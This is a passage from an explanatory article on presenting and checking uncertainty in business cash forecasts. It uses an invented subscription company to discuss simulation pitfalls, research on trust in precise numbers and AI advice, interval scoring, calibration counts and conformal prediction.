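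Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, asked 17,615 people in 12 studies to make predictions, then showed them an adviser's best guess with or without a range. The range made them about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's prediction over their own. The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, and one study included advice with random errors added, so a range can also make a poor forecast more persuasive.

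Older research found that people prefer confident advisers. Wake Forest University (2001) describes experiments in which students compared fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that 24 stocks would rise. Two-thirds said they would rather hire the overconfident one. The results are compatible if people dislike hesitation more than they dislike ranges, but the audience also matters. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think things through see moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. A board may still prefer a rival's "We'll be fine" to a cautious forecast, especially if it has no record of either person's accuracy.

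### "Probability of success" in retirement planning

Financial planners have shown simulation results to ordinary clients for more than two decades. Their software typically takes a client's savings and yearly spending, simulates investment returns, and reports a "probability of success", the share of trials in which the money lasts to a chosen age.

A client who sees 80% might read it as a good exam grade or as a one-in-five chance of poverty in old age. None of the experiments above tested the phrase, so they can't show how common either reading is. The second reading is usually wrong, because the basic calculation assumes the client keeps spending the same amount until the money runs out.

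Suppose a client retires with $1 million, withdraws $50,000 at the end of each year and wants the money to last 30 years. In one trial, investments earn 2% a year above inflation. The money runs out in the 26th year, so the trial counts as a failure. After ten years, however, the client would still have about $672,000 and could see that the plan was off course. Cutting withdrawals by 18%, to about $41,000 a year, would be unpleasant, but the money would then last the full 30 years if returns stayed the same.

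The single percentage also treats a trial that runs out of money one year early the same as one that runs out 15 years early. For these reasons, some planners prefer the term "probability of adjustment". They may also agree with the client on "guardrails", which are savings levels that trigger a cut or an increase in spending, and state how large the change would be.

The subscription company can do the same. In its simplest model, cash at the end of June is below $300,000 only if churn is above 4%, which happens in a third of trials. If the managers then cut costs by $10,000 a month from July, they save $60,000 by December, and the chance of running out falls from 33% to about 10%. They could tell the board: "There is a one-in-three chance that we will have to cut $10,000 a month from July, and a one-in-ten chance that cash runs out by December anyway." This assumes the cuts take effect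 at once and don't drive customers away. It also assumes churn stays the same all year, so that the June cash balance is a reliable warning.

### What analysts and decision makers want from each other

Analysts and decision makers can also disagree about what a forecast should tell them. In *From scientific models to decisions*, Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 scientists and 15 decision makers who work on natural disasters in New Zealand. When asked about uncertainty, the scientists talked about data, assumptions and model design, while the decision makers wanted to know what it meant for the choice they had to make.

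One decision maker recalled scientists' advice after two earthquakes in 2011 as "a 40% chance that this will recur" or "a once-in-40-year event". A once-in-40-year event has a 2.5% chance of happening in a given year, so if the 40% also refers to a single year, it is 16 times as high. The decision maker remembered the 40 but not what it measured, which is a good reason to state the event and the period in the same sentence as the number.

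The decision makers wanted different things. One needed scientists to give a figure such as 40% or 80%. Another thought knowing what the model was based on would have been more useful than a number, and mentioned a flood model that left out sea walls. Some scientists were reluctant to share all the uncertainty. One said there was "no way" to pass on everything, and that people who hear about uncertainty can quickly stop believing the results.

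Both groups saw value in scenarios and in working together early. The interviews covered one field in one country and recorded what people said they wanted, without testing which wording led to better decisions. A company can still apply the main lesson by translating each technical statement into its consequence. For example, "Churn has a right-skewed distribution" could become "Churn has more room to rise than to fall, so three years in four end with less cash than the plan."

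### A template for the board paper

The template below fits on half a page. The right-hand column fills it in for the subscription company.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should we raise money before the summer? |
| Chance, both ways | Cash lasts to the end of December in about 67 of 100 simulated years and runs out in 33. |
| Amount | Our middle estimate for year-end cash is $30,000. In 80 of 100 simulated years, it is between a shortfall of $60,000 and a balance of $100,000. |
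| Main assumptions | Monthly churn is between 2% and 6%, most likely 3%. We sign up 40 customers a month and spend $150,000. |
| Weakest input | The 6% is our judgment. With 5%, cash runs out in 17 of 100 simulated years, and with 7%, in 45. |
| Left out | Sign-ups could also vary, which would raise the 33 to about 39. |
| What we would do | If cash is below $300,000 at the end of June, we cut costs by $10,000 a month. |

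Someone on the board will probably still ask, "So what is the number?" The answer depends on what the number is for:

- For the budget: "About $30,000 at year end, but we are as likely to have less as more, and we could be $60,000 short."
- For fundraising: "About $60,000, if you want a 90% chance of getting through the year."

The range belongs in the same sentence as the estimate. The Toolkit warns that other people may repeat only the central number when they pass a result on.

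"What is the worst case?" is harder to answer, because the simulation's lowest possible result, a shortfall of $126,000, depends on the highest churn rate the managers entered, 6%. It would be better to give a bad result with its probability, then a specific event outside the range they entered: "In one of every 20 simulated years, we are short by $79,000 or more. The shortfall could also be larger than any we simulated. If a new rival pushed churn to 8% all year, we would be short by about $236,000."

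## Why a simple tool can make weak estimates look reliable

Suppose two companies have the same customers, prices and costs as the invented subscription company, and both simulate churn between 2% and 6%, most likely 3%. One took these numbers from 20 years of records, while the other opened last month and kept the tool's default values. Both get a 33% chance of running out of cash and a histogram of the same shape, because the formulas use the three churn numbers regardless of where they came from.

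With enough trials, the curve is smooth whether the churn range is a measurement or a guess, so smoothness isn't a sign of good data either. Real evidence often looks less impressive. Five years of actual churn rates make only five dots on a chart, while a simulation can produce 10,000 results from three guesses.

### Features that hide the difference

One example is the open-source package *Monte Carlo Business Decision Framework*, whose documentation promises statements like "75% chance of $200K+ annual savings" instead of "AI tools will save money". The documentation recommends the package to startup founders, product managers and others, but not to companies that have a data science team with specialized tools. The package's users are therefore often people who would find a mistake hard to spot.

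Once the package is installed, a single command runs an example with default values, so a user can get a result without estimating anything. The documentation prints these results for two presets of a model of AI tool adoption, each from 1,000 trials:

| Preset | Annual cost of the tools | Net annual benefit | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $10,800 | $61,538 ± $16,261 | 570% ± 151% |
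| Aggressive | $4,800 | $565,544 ± $84,549 | 11,782% ± 1,761% |

If the figures after the ± are standard deviations, rerunning the simulation would typically change the first benefit by more than $500 and the second by more than $2,500, so the last three digits of both are noise.

A bigger problem is that neither range accounts for a company's main uncertainty, namely which preset resembles it. The two benefits are about $504,000 apart, almost six times their combined standard deviation, so under either preset, the other's result is practically impossible. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, the chance of saving $200,000 is close to zero with the conservative preset and close to 100% with the aggressive one, and neither matches the advertised 75%.

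The documentation also offers a template to copy. Its formula sets the annual benefit at 15–25% of the investment and then subtracts the whole investment, so the return is always between −85% and −75%, whatever amount the user enters. That could be right for the first year of a long project, but a user who applied it to the whole project would reject every proposal. The documentation calls its examples "tested and working" and mentions 92 passing tests. Such tests can show that the software runs, but not that 15–25% is a sensible benefit for any particular company. The package does let users list every parameter and edit every formula, which many commercial products do not allow.

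Other common features also make guesses look like data:

- Entry forms with three boxes have no space for a source, so a measured value and a guess look the same as soon as someone has typed them in.
- A large trial count sounds like a large sample. But a poll of 10,000 people contains 10,000 observations, while a simulation with 10,000 trials contains none, because the computer generates every result from the input ranges.
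- Decimals suggest that someone measured carefully, although software can print as many as its designer likes.
- A single score, such as "risk: 33%", removes even the width of the range, which would have shown that the estimate is rough.

Newer products require even less input. Salesforce's forecasting feature needs only past data and a time horizon. In *Forecasting Without the Data Science Team*, Wadhwa (2026) writes that the model "has quietly disappeared into the platform". Using past data avoids invented inputs, but users have less reason to ask about the model's assumptions. Wadhwa adds that the feature doesn't replace human judgment or knowledge of the business.

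*Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) describes a system in which AI models interpret a manager's goal and a separate program does every calculation, which prevents the AI from inventing results. In a case study with 965,991 subscriptions, the system recommended a 10% discount to reduce churn among frequent users. It calculated the effect by lowering the price in a model that predicts churn from price, usage and length of subscription. This estimate is right only if customers who receive a discount behave like similar customers who already pay less. The system gives single figures without ranges, and although the same inputs always produce the same output, that output can still be wrong.

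Before believing "75% chance of $200K+ annual savings", a reader would need to know:

- what the savings are measured against, and whether they include the cost of the tools and of training staff
- who chose each input range, and from what evidence
- which input changes the 75% most, and what the figure would be if that input were worse
- whether the model lets several things go wrong together
- which events it leaves out, such as staff not using the tools
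- how earlier forecasts made this way turned out

The full advertisement adds a 15% chance of breaking even and a 10% chance of a $30,000 loss. The three percentages total 100%, which leaves no chance of saving $50,000 or $100,000. Few simulations would produce such a gap, so the figures are probably illustrative and were never calculated.

### Does precision make people believe a number?

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested how people respond to precise numbers in two experiments published in 2014. In the first, 187 students read answers to questions and judged how confident the person answering had been. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more trust from clients* (2013), they judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" more confident than people who gave answers like "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 people guessed prices in a game and chose audience members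 to advise them. They preferred those who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that the experiments concern the appearance of confidence, not real expertise, so a charlatan could exploit the effect.

In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Loschelder (2020) found a weaker effect in the same direction among 195 people. More precise advice had somewhat more influence, apparently because people thought it was better, and very precise advice did not backfire.

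A simulation can print "33.4%" whether its inputs were measured or guessed, so the decimal place doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. Trusting precision is more reasonable when the number comes from a person, since Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people who gave more significant figures in their estimates tended to be both more confident and more accurate.

In the largest experiment, however, people believed a risk estimate slightly more and remembered it better when it was a whole number. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable...*, showed 3,422 people a fictional lifetime risk of kidney cancer with zero to three decimal places, such as 2%, 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%. Using a questionnaire with 17 questions instead of 11 did not make the estimate more believable.

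A possible explanation is that people expect precision to suit the subject. They may accept a distance of exactly 2,611 miles but find a lifetime cancer risk given to three decimal places absurd. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a similar principle, that an estimate should be only as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows. These experiments did not test cash forecasts, so a board might react either way to "33.4%", but rounding it does no harm.

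Gaertig and Simmons found that a range can make even poor advice more persuasive. The effect was similar for 75% and 95% ranges, and whether or not participants could see how well the adviser had done before. The researchers calculated the ranges from real data, but a range around a guess would probably persuade people just as well.

### Trust in forecasts and analysis from AI

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarizes research on two opposite mistakes people make with automation. They rely too much on systems that seem competent, and they abandon algorithms after seeing them make an error. Managers can rely too much on an annual cash forecast for months, because nobody sees an error until the year is over. One bad year could then lead them to drop a tool whose ranges were reasonable.

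*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* describes a 2025 experiment by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders in which nearly 300 executives and managers predicted the price of Nvidia's shares a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and the other half talked to colleagues. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse. Discussion with colleagues made people more cautious and improved their forecasts. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made users feel assured. The experiment covered one company's shares over one month, so the difference in accuracy could partly be luck, but the rise in confidence doesn't depend on what the share price did.

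The closest test of people using forecasts in their own work comes from a German hospital. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed AI forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences to 16 staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, participants scored at least 0.94 at finding the days that needed action, with or without uncertainty bands. When asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts, they scored only 0.28 to 0.50. The bands still lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale.

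The researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks, although the on-screen explanation described the width of the bands as the AI model's certainty. This was reasonable in an experiment, but it shows how easily people can mistake an invented range for a calculated one.

Users may not look for weak estimates. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated analyses. They checked the procedure first and asked whether the results made sense only once something looked wrong. A simulation built on a bad churn range would pass a check of its procedure, and users who see a smooth, plausible chart have little reason to question the results.

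*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a medical prediction system with a visual interface. Its developers observed, without running an experiment, that clinicians trusted its predictions unconditionally, including some the developers knew were wrong. Other users were less trusting. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries and reports from a research tool at an average of 3.02 out of 5.

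None of these studies gave managers a simulated forecast for their own company and varied the quality of its inputs, so it is unknown how often managers mistake a guess for a measurement, or whether a smoother chart makes the mistake more common.

### The case against simulation, and the reply

Pergler and Freeman (2008), in *Probabilistic modeling as an exploratory decision-making tool*, set out the arguments for and against the method. They wrote as consultants at McKinsey, which advises companies on risk, so they had an interest in defending the method, but they also discuss its critics' objections at length.

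The critics' first complaint is false precision. Managers enter opinions about the future and get back percentages that look like casino odds. Pergler and Freeman attribute this to a confusion between two meanings of probability: the inputs express someone's degree of belief, but readers treat the output as how often something will actually happen. Pergler and Freeman consider a claim such as "95% safe" meaningful for thousands of small, similar risks with a long history, but rarely for a one-off business decision. For the subscription company, chance variation in which customers cancel is a risk of the first kind, while uncertainty about next year's churn rate is closer to that of a one-off decision.

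Missing events do the most damage when the reported risk is low. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of running out of cash but omits an independent event, such as a major lawsuit, that has a 5% chance of using up all the money. The real chance is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%

This is more than three times the reported figure, whereas the same omission would raise a reported 33% only to 37%. Reassuring results therefore need more scrutiny than alarming ones.

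The model's structure can also be wrong. Inputs that moved separately in normal years may worsen together in a crisis, when the company most needs an accurate forecast. Pergler and Freeman note that financial institutions led the way in using such models and were also the worst hit by the credit crisis of the time.

Finally, people can adjust the inputs to get the result they want. In a single-number plan, a project's sponsor can adjust one figure per input. In a simulation, the sponsor can adjust at least three, plus the correlations. Changing only the highest churn rate gives the subscription company a risk of 17%, 33% or 53%. Pergler and Freeman describe an executive whose staff presented probability distributions for every proposed project, year after year, all showing a 0% chance of being unprofitable. Several of the projects ended well below break-even, and nobody ever discussed why.

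Defenders of simulation reply that a single-number forecast rests on the same guesses without showing them. The subscription company's original plan also depends on an opinion about churn, and because it shows only $70,000, it leaves out the chance of running out of cash. A model at least makes the opinion explicit, so someone can ask why the highest churn is 6% and try 8%. Pergler and Freeman think simulation becomes very useful once managers stop expecting it to give the true probabilities. They value it mainly for the discussion it starts and for showing which uncertainties matter. One company they describe had been misvaluing its projects by 8–10% because it combined the most likely values of inputs that had more room to get worse than better.

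Pergler and Freeman accept a conclusion such as "we have a 30% chance of meeting our targets" if it begins with "If our major assumptions on market behavior are correct". They reject the claim that a company is protected against all its risks at a 98% confidence level.

The reply is convincing for people who build the model or can change it. It is weaker for a board that sees only the finished chart, because the chart hides the guesses as much as a single-number plan does and makes them look more scientific. The executive with the risk-free projects had full distributions, but they exposed nothing because nobody compared them with the results.

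### Fixed scenarios without probabilities

A company can avoid invented probabilities by describing a few specific futures instead. For the subscription company, they might be:

| Scenario | Year-end cash |
|---|---|
| Churn stays at 3% | $70,000 |
| A new rival doubles churn from July | $9,000 |
| A new rival doubles churn from April | −$52,000 |

These are clearly not measured odds. The table also shows that the company could barely survive a rival that arrives in July but not one that arrives in April, which the simulation with a constant churn rate can't show. Managers can watch for a rival's arrival and plan a response.

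But scenarios are as easy to tune as input ranges, since a sponsor can leave out April. They also don't show how much money the company would need to be 90% safe, and Pergler and Freeman consider them inadequate when several risks can add up. If the inputs that decide the result are all guesses, it is more honest to present a few scenarios and the 4% churn threshold than a percentage. If records support most inputs, the company can simulate those and present the remaining guess as scenarios, such as "33% if churn can reach 6%, and 53% if it can reach 8%".

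### Safeguards the tool can add

Researchers have tested safeguards similar to some of those below, mostly with AI advice or weather forecasts. None of the studies described here tested these safeguards in a business simulation tool.

**A source label on each input.** The label should stay next to the result when someone exports it. For the subscription company, it could look like this:

| Input | Value | Source |
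|---|---|---|
| Lowest and most likely churn | 2% and 3% | Company records |
| Highest churn | 6% | Managers' judgment |
| New customers | 40 a month | Current rate, no range entered |
| Late payments | Not in the model | – |

The software can add the label "default value, not changed" without relying on the user. An experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) gives some support for labels. People relied less on wrong AI answers that cited sources, whereas explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. But someone has to check the sources, and according to *Beyond fabrication*, finding a number in a cited document is poor evidence that the number came from there.

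**Showing a grade for evidence quality beside the range** is the safeguard with the most direct test. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three experiments in which about 920 members of the public played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area at risk of wildfire. Each chart showed a wind forecast with a 50% interval, and most also showed whether the forecasters' confidence was low, medium or high. Participants had to decide whether to switch off the power in case the wind exceeded 50 miles an hour. The experiment's payments made switching off the better choice when the chance of such wind was above 35%.

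A low-confidence label made people more likely to switch off when the chance was 25%, but less likely to when it was 50% or 75%. The payments depended only on the stated chance, so in both cases the label moved people away from the choice that paid best on average. A high-confidence label had little effect. Some symbols, and some designs drawn directly on the interval, worked about as well as text.

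The experiments show that people notice and use a grade even when the chart already includes a range, but not that the grade improves their decisions. A board told that the evidence for a 33% risk is weak might hesitate, so the grade should come with a next step, such as "weak: no data on churn in a recession; ask two similar companies". Plain words are also safer than traffic-light colors, which participants strongly associated with danger, because a red mark for weak evidence could be mistaken for a forecast of bad results.

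A tool could show the break-even churn rate instead of a probability while the most influential input is still a default value or has no source. This is the only safeguard here that keeps a baseless figure from reaching the board. An impatient user can still get around it by typing "industry data" into the source box or getting a percentage from a chatbot. The tool should therefore show which missing record the user needs to supply to see the probability.

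**A visible list of excluded events**

General warnings have done little to help people judge when to trust AI systems. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK different introductions to an AI system that assesses skin lesions. Explaining the system's limitations had small and inconsistent effects on how well people's trust matched its performance. The match between their ratings of individual predictions and the system's performance depended more on which cases they saw, which explained about ten times as much of the variation as the introductions did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another experiment, in which 400 people saw either a permanent disclaimer or one of two other warnings. The warnings sometimes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not help people tell good advice from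 bad.

Readers may take an excluded event more seriously if they can see its financial effect. A note that the model ignores late payments is easy to skip, but the board may ask about it if the note adds that customers paying a month late would turn the plan's $70,000 into a $40,000 shortfall.

A slider next to the result could let the user stretch the range for churn, the weakest input, and watch the chance of running out of cash change. Seeing how much depends on one guess may work better than reading about it, given how much the cases mattered in Ventura and colleagues' experiment. But no study here tests such a slider, and a sponsor could use it to narrow the range until the risk looks acceptable. The tool should therefore only allow widening, or keep the first result on display next to the latest one.

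The tool could ask managers to write down their own estimate of the risk before it shows the simulated one. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites an experiment in which making people engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance but took more effort. A manager who wrote "5%" and then sees 33% has a reason to find out which input explains the difference.

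More detail about uncertainty is not always better. In an experiment with AI-generated answers, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the uncertainty of single words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without helping them find errors. Marking how certain the AI was about the links between facts made people less likely to check other sources. A forecasting tool that puts an uncertainty badge on every cell could have similar effects, so it is better to mark only the one or two inputs that could change the decision.

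## Checking the ranges against what happened

A source label shows where a churn range came from. To learn whether ranges from that source are wide enough, the subscription company has to compare them with actual results, which it can start collecting with its first forecast.

### What to record

The managers should save each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. One short entry per forecast is enough:

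| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | January 2 |
| Quantity | Average monthly churn among paying customers, January to March |
| 80% interval | 2.6% to 4.9% |
| Source of the range | Managers' judgment |
| Model version | Version 3, one churn rate per trial |
| Outcome | 3.9%, entered on April 3 |

The model version matters because an old model's misses are weak evidence about its replacement. A saved copy of the model also lets someone rerun it with the actual inputs. Suppose churn turns out to be 5% and the company ends the year $95,000 short, instead of $70,000 ahead as planned. At 5% churn the model gives a shortfall of $65,000, so churn accounts for $135,000 of the gap. The other $30,000 must come from something else, such as late payments or higher costs.

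The record should also mention anything the managers did in response to the forecast. If they cut costs by $10,000 a month from July, they need to subtract the $60,000 saved from year-end cash before comparing it with a forecast that assumed no cuts.

### What one outcome can show

Whether the company still has cash at the end of December will not prove the one-in-three warning right or wrong. If it does, someone will probably say the warning was wrong, but when a one-in-three forecast of running out is correct, the company still has cash two times out of three.

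A single outcome can still favor one forecast over another. Suppose the sales director put the chance of running out of cash at 5%, while the simulation put it at 33%. If cash runs out, that favors the simulation strongly, because it gave that outcome almost seven times the director's probability. If cash lasts, that favors the director only slightly, because 95% is 1.4 times 67%. A single outcome can be strong evidence against a forecast of near certainty, but not against a forecast of one in three.

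Election forecasts have the same problem. On the day of the 2016 US presidential election, one group of forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning and another gave her 71.9%. In *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, Novak (2016) suggested judging them by the 50 state results instead of the national one. If a forecaster gives the favorite in every state an 80% chance, about ten favorites should lose. If all 50 win, the forecaster was far too cautious, since 50 wins would have a chance of about 1 in 70,000 if the states were independent, which Novak calls a big assumption. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) add that when calibration is hard to check, incentives may influence how much uncertainty forecasters admit to.

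The company can group its own forecasts in the same way. If it gave each of 30 independent events a one-in-three chance, about 10 should happen, and typically between 7 and 13 will.

### Counting hits

The basic test for intervals is to count how many contained the outcome. Of 20 independent 80% intervals, 16 should on average. If the intervals are sound, the chance that 12 or fewer contain the outcome is about 3%, which Excel calculates with BINOM.DIST(12, 20, 0.8, TRUE). A company that flags a method when the count is 12 or lower will therefore rarely flag a sound one. The next table shows how often this rule would detect an unsound method.

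| True coverage of the "80%" intervals | Chance of 12 or fewer hits in 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 36%, as for the finance executives | 99% |

Checking twenty intervals is enough to detect gross overconfidence, but usually not a mild case. If the company checked 100 intervals and treated 72 or fewer hits as a warning, it would detect a true coverage of 70% about 70% of the time, with the same 3% risk of a false alarm.

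Bank supervisors face this trade-off with much more data. Banks estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, then count the days in 250 when they exceed it, which are called exceptions. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would mean rejecting 10.8% of accurate models and accepting 12.8% of models whose true coverage is 97% instead of 99%. No single cutoff makes both errors rare, so the committee, which sets international banking standards, uses three zones. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. In the amber zone, supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model before they act.

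The same rule applied to twenty 80% intervals gives a green zone of up to 6 misses, an amber zone of 7 to 11, and a red zone of 12 or more. A company in the amber zone could check which inputs caused the misses, while one in the red zone should widen its ranges before using them for another decision.

Ranges that contain the outcome too often may be too wide. If 80% intervals are sound, all 20 in a set will contain the outcome only about 1% of the time. Novak, a former astrophysicist, recalls nervous researchers who widened their ranges so that no later study could prove them wrong. If the subscription company did the same, it could raise far more money than it needs.

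These calculations assume independent forecasts. If the company forecasts its cash 12 months ahead every month, 20 forecasts cover only 31 months. Consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, so one bad quarter can make many of them miss. If the monthly surprises are independent and follow a bell curve, the 20 results carry about as much information as four independent ones. Persistent changes in churn would reduce that number further. The managers can count only forecasts that don't overlap, or add forecasts of next month's churn, which provide 12 separate periods a year. Halkiewicz (2026) points out in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* that errors in those can still be related, because a model that predicts too high today will probably do so tomorrow.

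### A score that penalizes useless width

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the actual outcome, is easy to manipulate. A manager could forecast churn of 0% to 100% in four months out of five and 3.00% to 3.01% in the fifth. About 80% of those intervals would contain the actual churn, although none would be useful for planning.

The *interval score*, also called the Winkler score, accounts for width as well as misses:

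score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, so for an 80% interval it is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. Lower scores are better. If actual churn is 6%, a range of 2–5% scores 3 + 10 × 1 = 13, while a range of 2–8% scores 6. If churn is 4%, the narrow range scores 3 and the wide one scores 6. Over ten years in which churn is 6% once and 4% otherwise, the narrow range averages 4 and the wide one averages 6.

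With this multiplier, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the percentiles they actually believe. Raising the upper end of a range by a small amount always adds that amount to the score, but it reduces the penalty by ten times as much whenever the outcome is above the new end. Raising it is worthwhile only while the chance of a higher outcome exceeds one in ten, so the best upper end is the 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 10th.

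Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the score to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. They also show why coverage and average width are not enough. In a simulation, they made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for 95% intervals.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to current conditions | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
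| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Built to have the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method had almost perfect coverage. It also had the narrowest intervals, because they shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. Its few misses were therefore large, and it scored worse than the first method.

This can also happen with real forecasts. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares two flu models with intervals of similar width. One model's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, and the other's contained all of them. The first model's coverage was closer to 80%, but its score was worse because of the penalties for its misses.

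The company can use the score to compare its managers' ranges with a simple alternative, such as a range calculated from past years. Both methods must forecast the same quantity over the same periods. Churn scores are in percentage points and cash scores are in dollars, so the two cannot be added. Periods must match because every method scores better in a calm year.

### Widening ranges by past misses

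A company can use its record of past misses to correct the next range. One method is *conformal prediction*, which measures how far past outcomes fell outside their ranges and widens the next range by an amount that would have covered enough of them. Suppose the company has nine earlier forecasts of quarterly churn, each with an 80% interval.

| Quarter | Stated range | Actual churn | Distance outside |
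|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5–3.5% | 3.1% | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2.6–3.6% | 3.9% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.0–4.0% | 3.6% | −0.4 |
| 4 | 2.8–3.8% | 2.6% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4–3.4% | 2.9% | −0.5 |
| 6 | 2.5–3.5% | 4.3% | 0.8 |
| 7 | 3.2–4.2% | 3.5% | −0.3 |
| 8 | 2.9–3.9% | 4.4% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 3.3–4.3% | 4.2% | −0.1 |

A negative distance means that the outcome was inside the range, and shows how far it was from the nearer end. Only five of the nine ranges contained the outcome. The correction takes three steps:

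1. Sort the distances from lowest to highest: −0.5, −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8.
2. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of forecasts plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth distance is 0.5.
3. Move both ends of the next range outward by that distance. A stated range of 3.0–4.0% becomes 2.5–4.5%.

The "plus one" counts the new forecast. If its distance is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the distance now ranked eighth. The company can then enter 2.5% and 4.5% as the 10th and 90th percentiles of next quarter's churn. With a bell curve, these percentiles raise the estimated chance of churn above 4% from 10% to about 26%.

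This version moves both ends equally, although three of the four misses were on the high side. The company could instead correct each end separately, allowing a 10% chance of a miss on each side. With nine forecasts, it would use the largest miss on each side, 0.2 below and 0.8 above. The next range would then be 2.8–4.8%, which is just as wide but extends further toward bad outcomes.

A correction based on nine past forecasts is rough. Coverage would average 80% across many companies in the same position, but it would vary between them with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Higher confidence levels need more history. *A level is not a rank* (Lalakiya, 2026) gives a minimum of nine past misses for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. By the same formula, an 80% interval needs at least four.

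Software does not always enforce these limits. Lalakiya audited ten packages and found that one, statsforecast, uses only two past periods by default. Two past forecast errors can support coverage of at most two-thirds, but the package still returned ordinary-looking 90% intervals. In the main test, those intervals contained 58% of outcomes.

With enough suitable data, the correction works well. Epstein and colleagues applied it to the AI models' 99% ranges for estimation puzzles, which had contained the answer only about 65% of the time. After the correction, coverage was about 99% and the average interval score fell by 54%. They fitted the correction on 500 puzzles and tested it on another 500 from the same collection, so the new questions closely resembled the old ones. The correction may work less well for business forecasts, because next year's market may differ more from last year's.

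### When the future stops resembling the past

Conformal prediction assumes that past and future misses are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose traffic permanently triples on December 1 because of a viral video. Misses from January to November are then useless for setting December's range.

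They also simulated a milder break, in which the average jumped by one standard deviation just after the method had measured its past misses. Coverage of the 90% intervals fell to about 84%. Using only the 50 most recent misses didn't help (coverage was 81%), because those also came from before the jump.

Recent errors are more useful than older ones when conditions change gradually. Halkiewicz tested this on six real data series and 93 from a forecasting competition. Using only recent errors gave a better interval score than using the full history in 86% of comparisons, with a median improvement of 12.3%. The best number of errors to use grows more slowly than the history. In the standard case, it is only four times as large when the history is eight times as long.

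Another method adjusts the stated confidence level after every outcome. A company that wants 80% coverage might switch to an 84% interval if its first forecast is a miss, or a 79% interval if it is a hit. One miss then raises the level as much as four hits lower it, which pushes long-run coverage toward 80%. In the simulation by Stocker and colleagues, this method kept coverage near its 90% target over the 300 observations after the jump. It suits a daily forecast better than an annual one, which allows only one adjustment a year.

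No correction of this kind can adjust the range in time for the first surprise. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains that the forecaster has to set the range before seeing the outcome, so an unexpected shift can make a miss almost certain. For the subscription company, that shift could be a new rival, a price rise or a different type of customer. The managers still have to add these events to the simulation themselves.

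If managers know that the software will widen their ranges, they may start entering narrower ones, and their past misses will no longer reliably show how much widening is needed.

### A test on 1,887 business customers

A company can use a *backtest* to get its first results without waiting years. It picks a past date, makes a forecast using only the information available then, and compares the forecast with what happened. It then moves the date forward and repeats the test.

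In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) backtested forecasts from their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. The test used 67 months of data and included 1,887 business customers. They forecast each customer's monthly spending for the six months after each of eight past dates, spaced three months apart. The system had already widened its ranges with conformal prediction, using its earlier errors for each customer.

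| Customer's demand | 80% ranges that held | 95% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth: regular orders of similar size | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Erratic: regular orders of varying size | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Intermittent: infrequent orders of similar size | 71.4% | 74.1% |
| Lumpy: infrequent orders of varying size | 71.0% | 74.2% |
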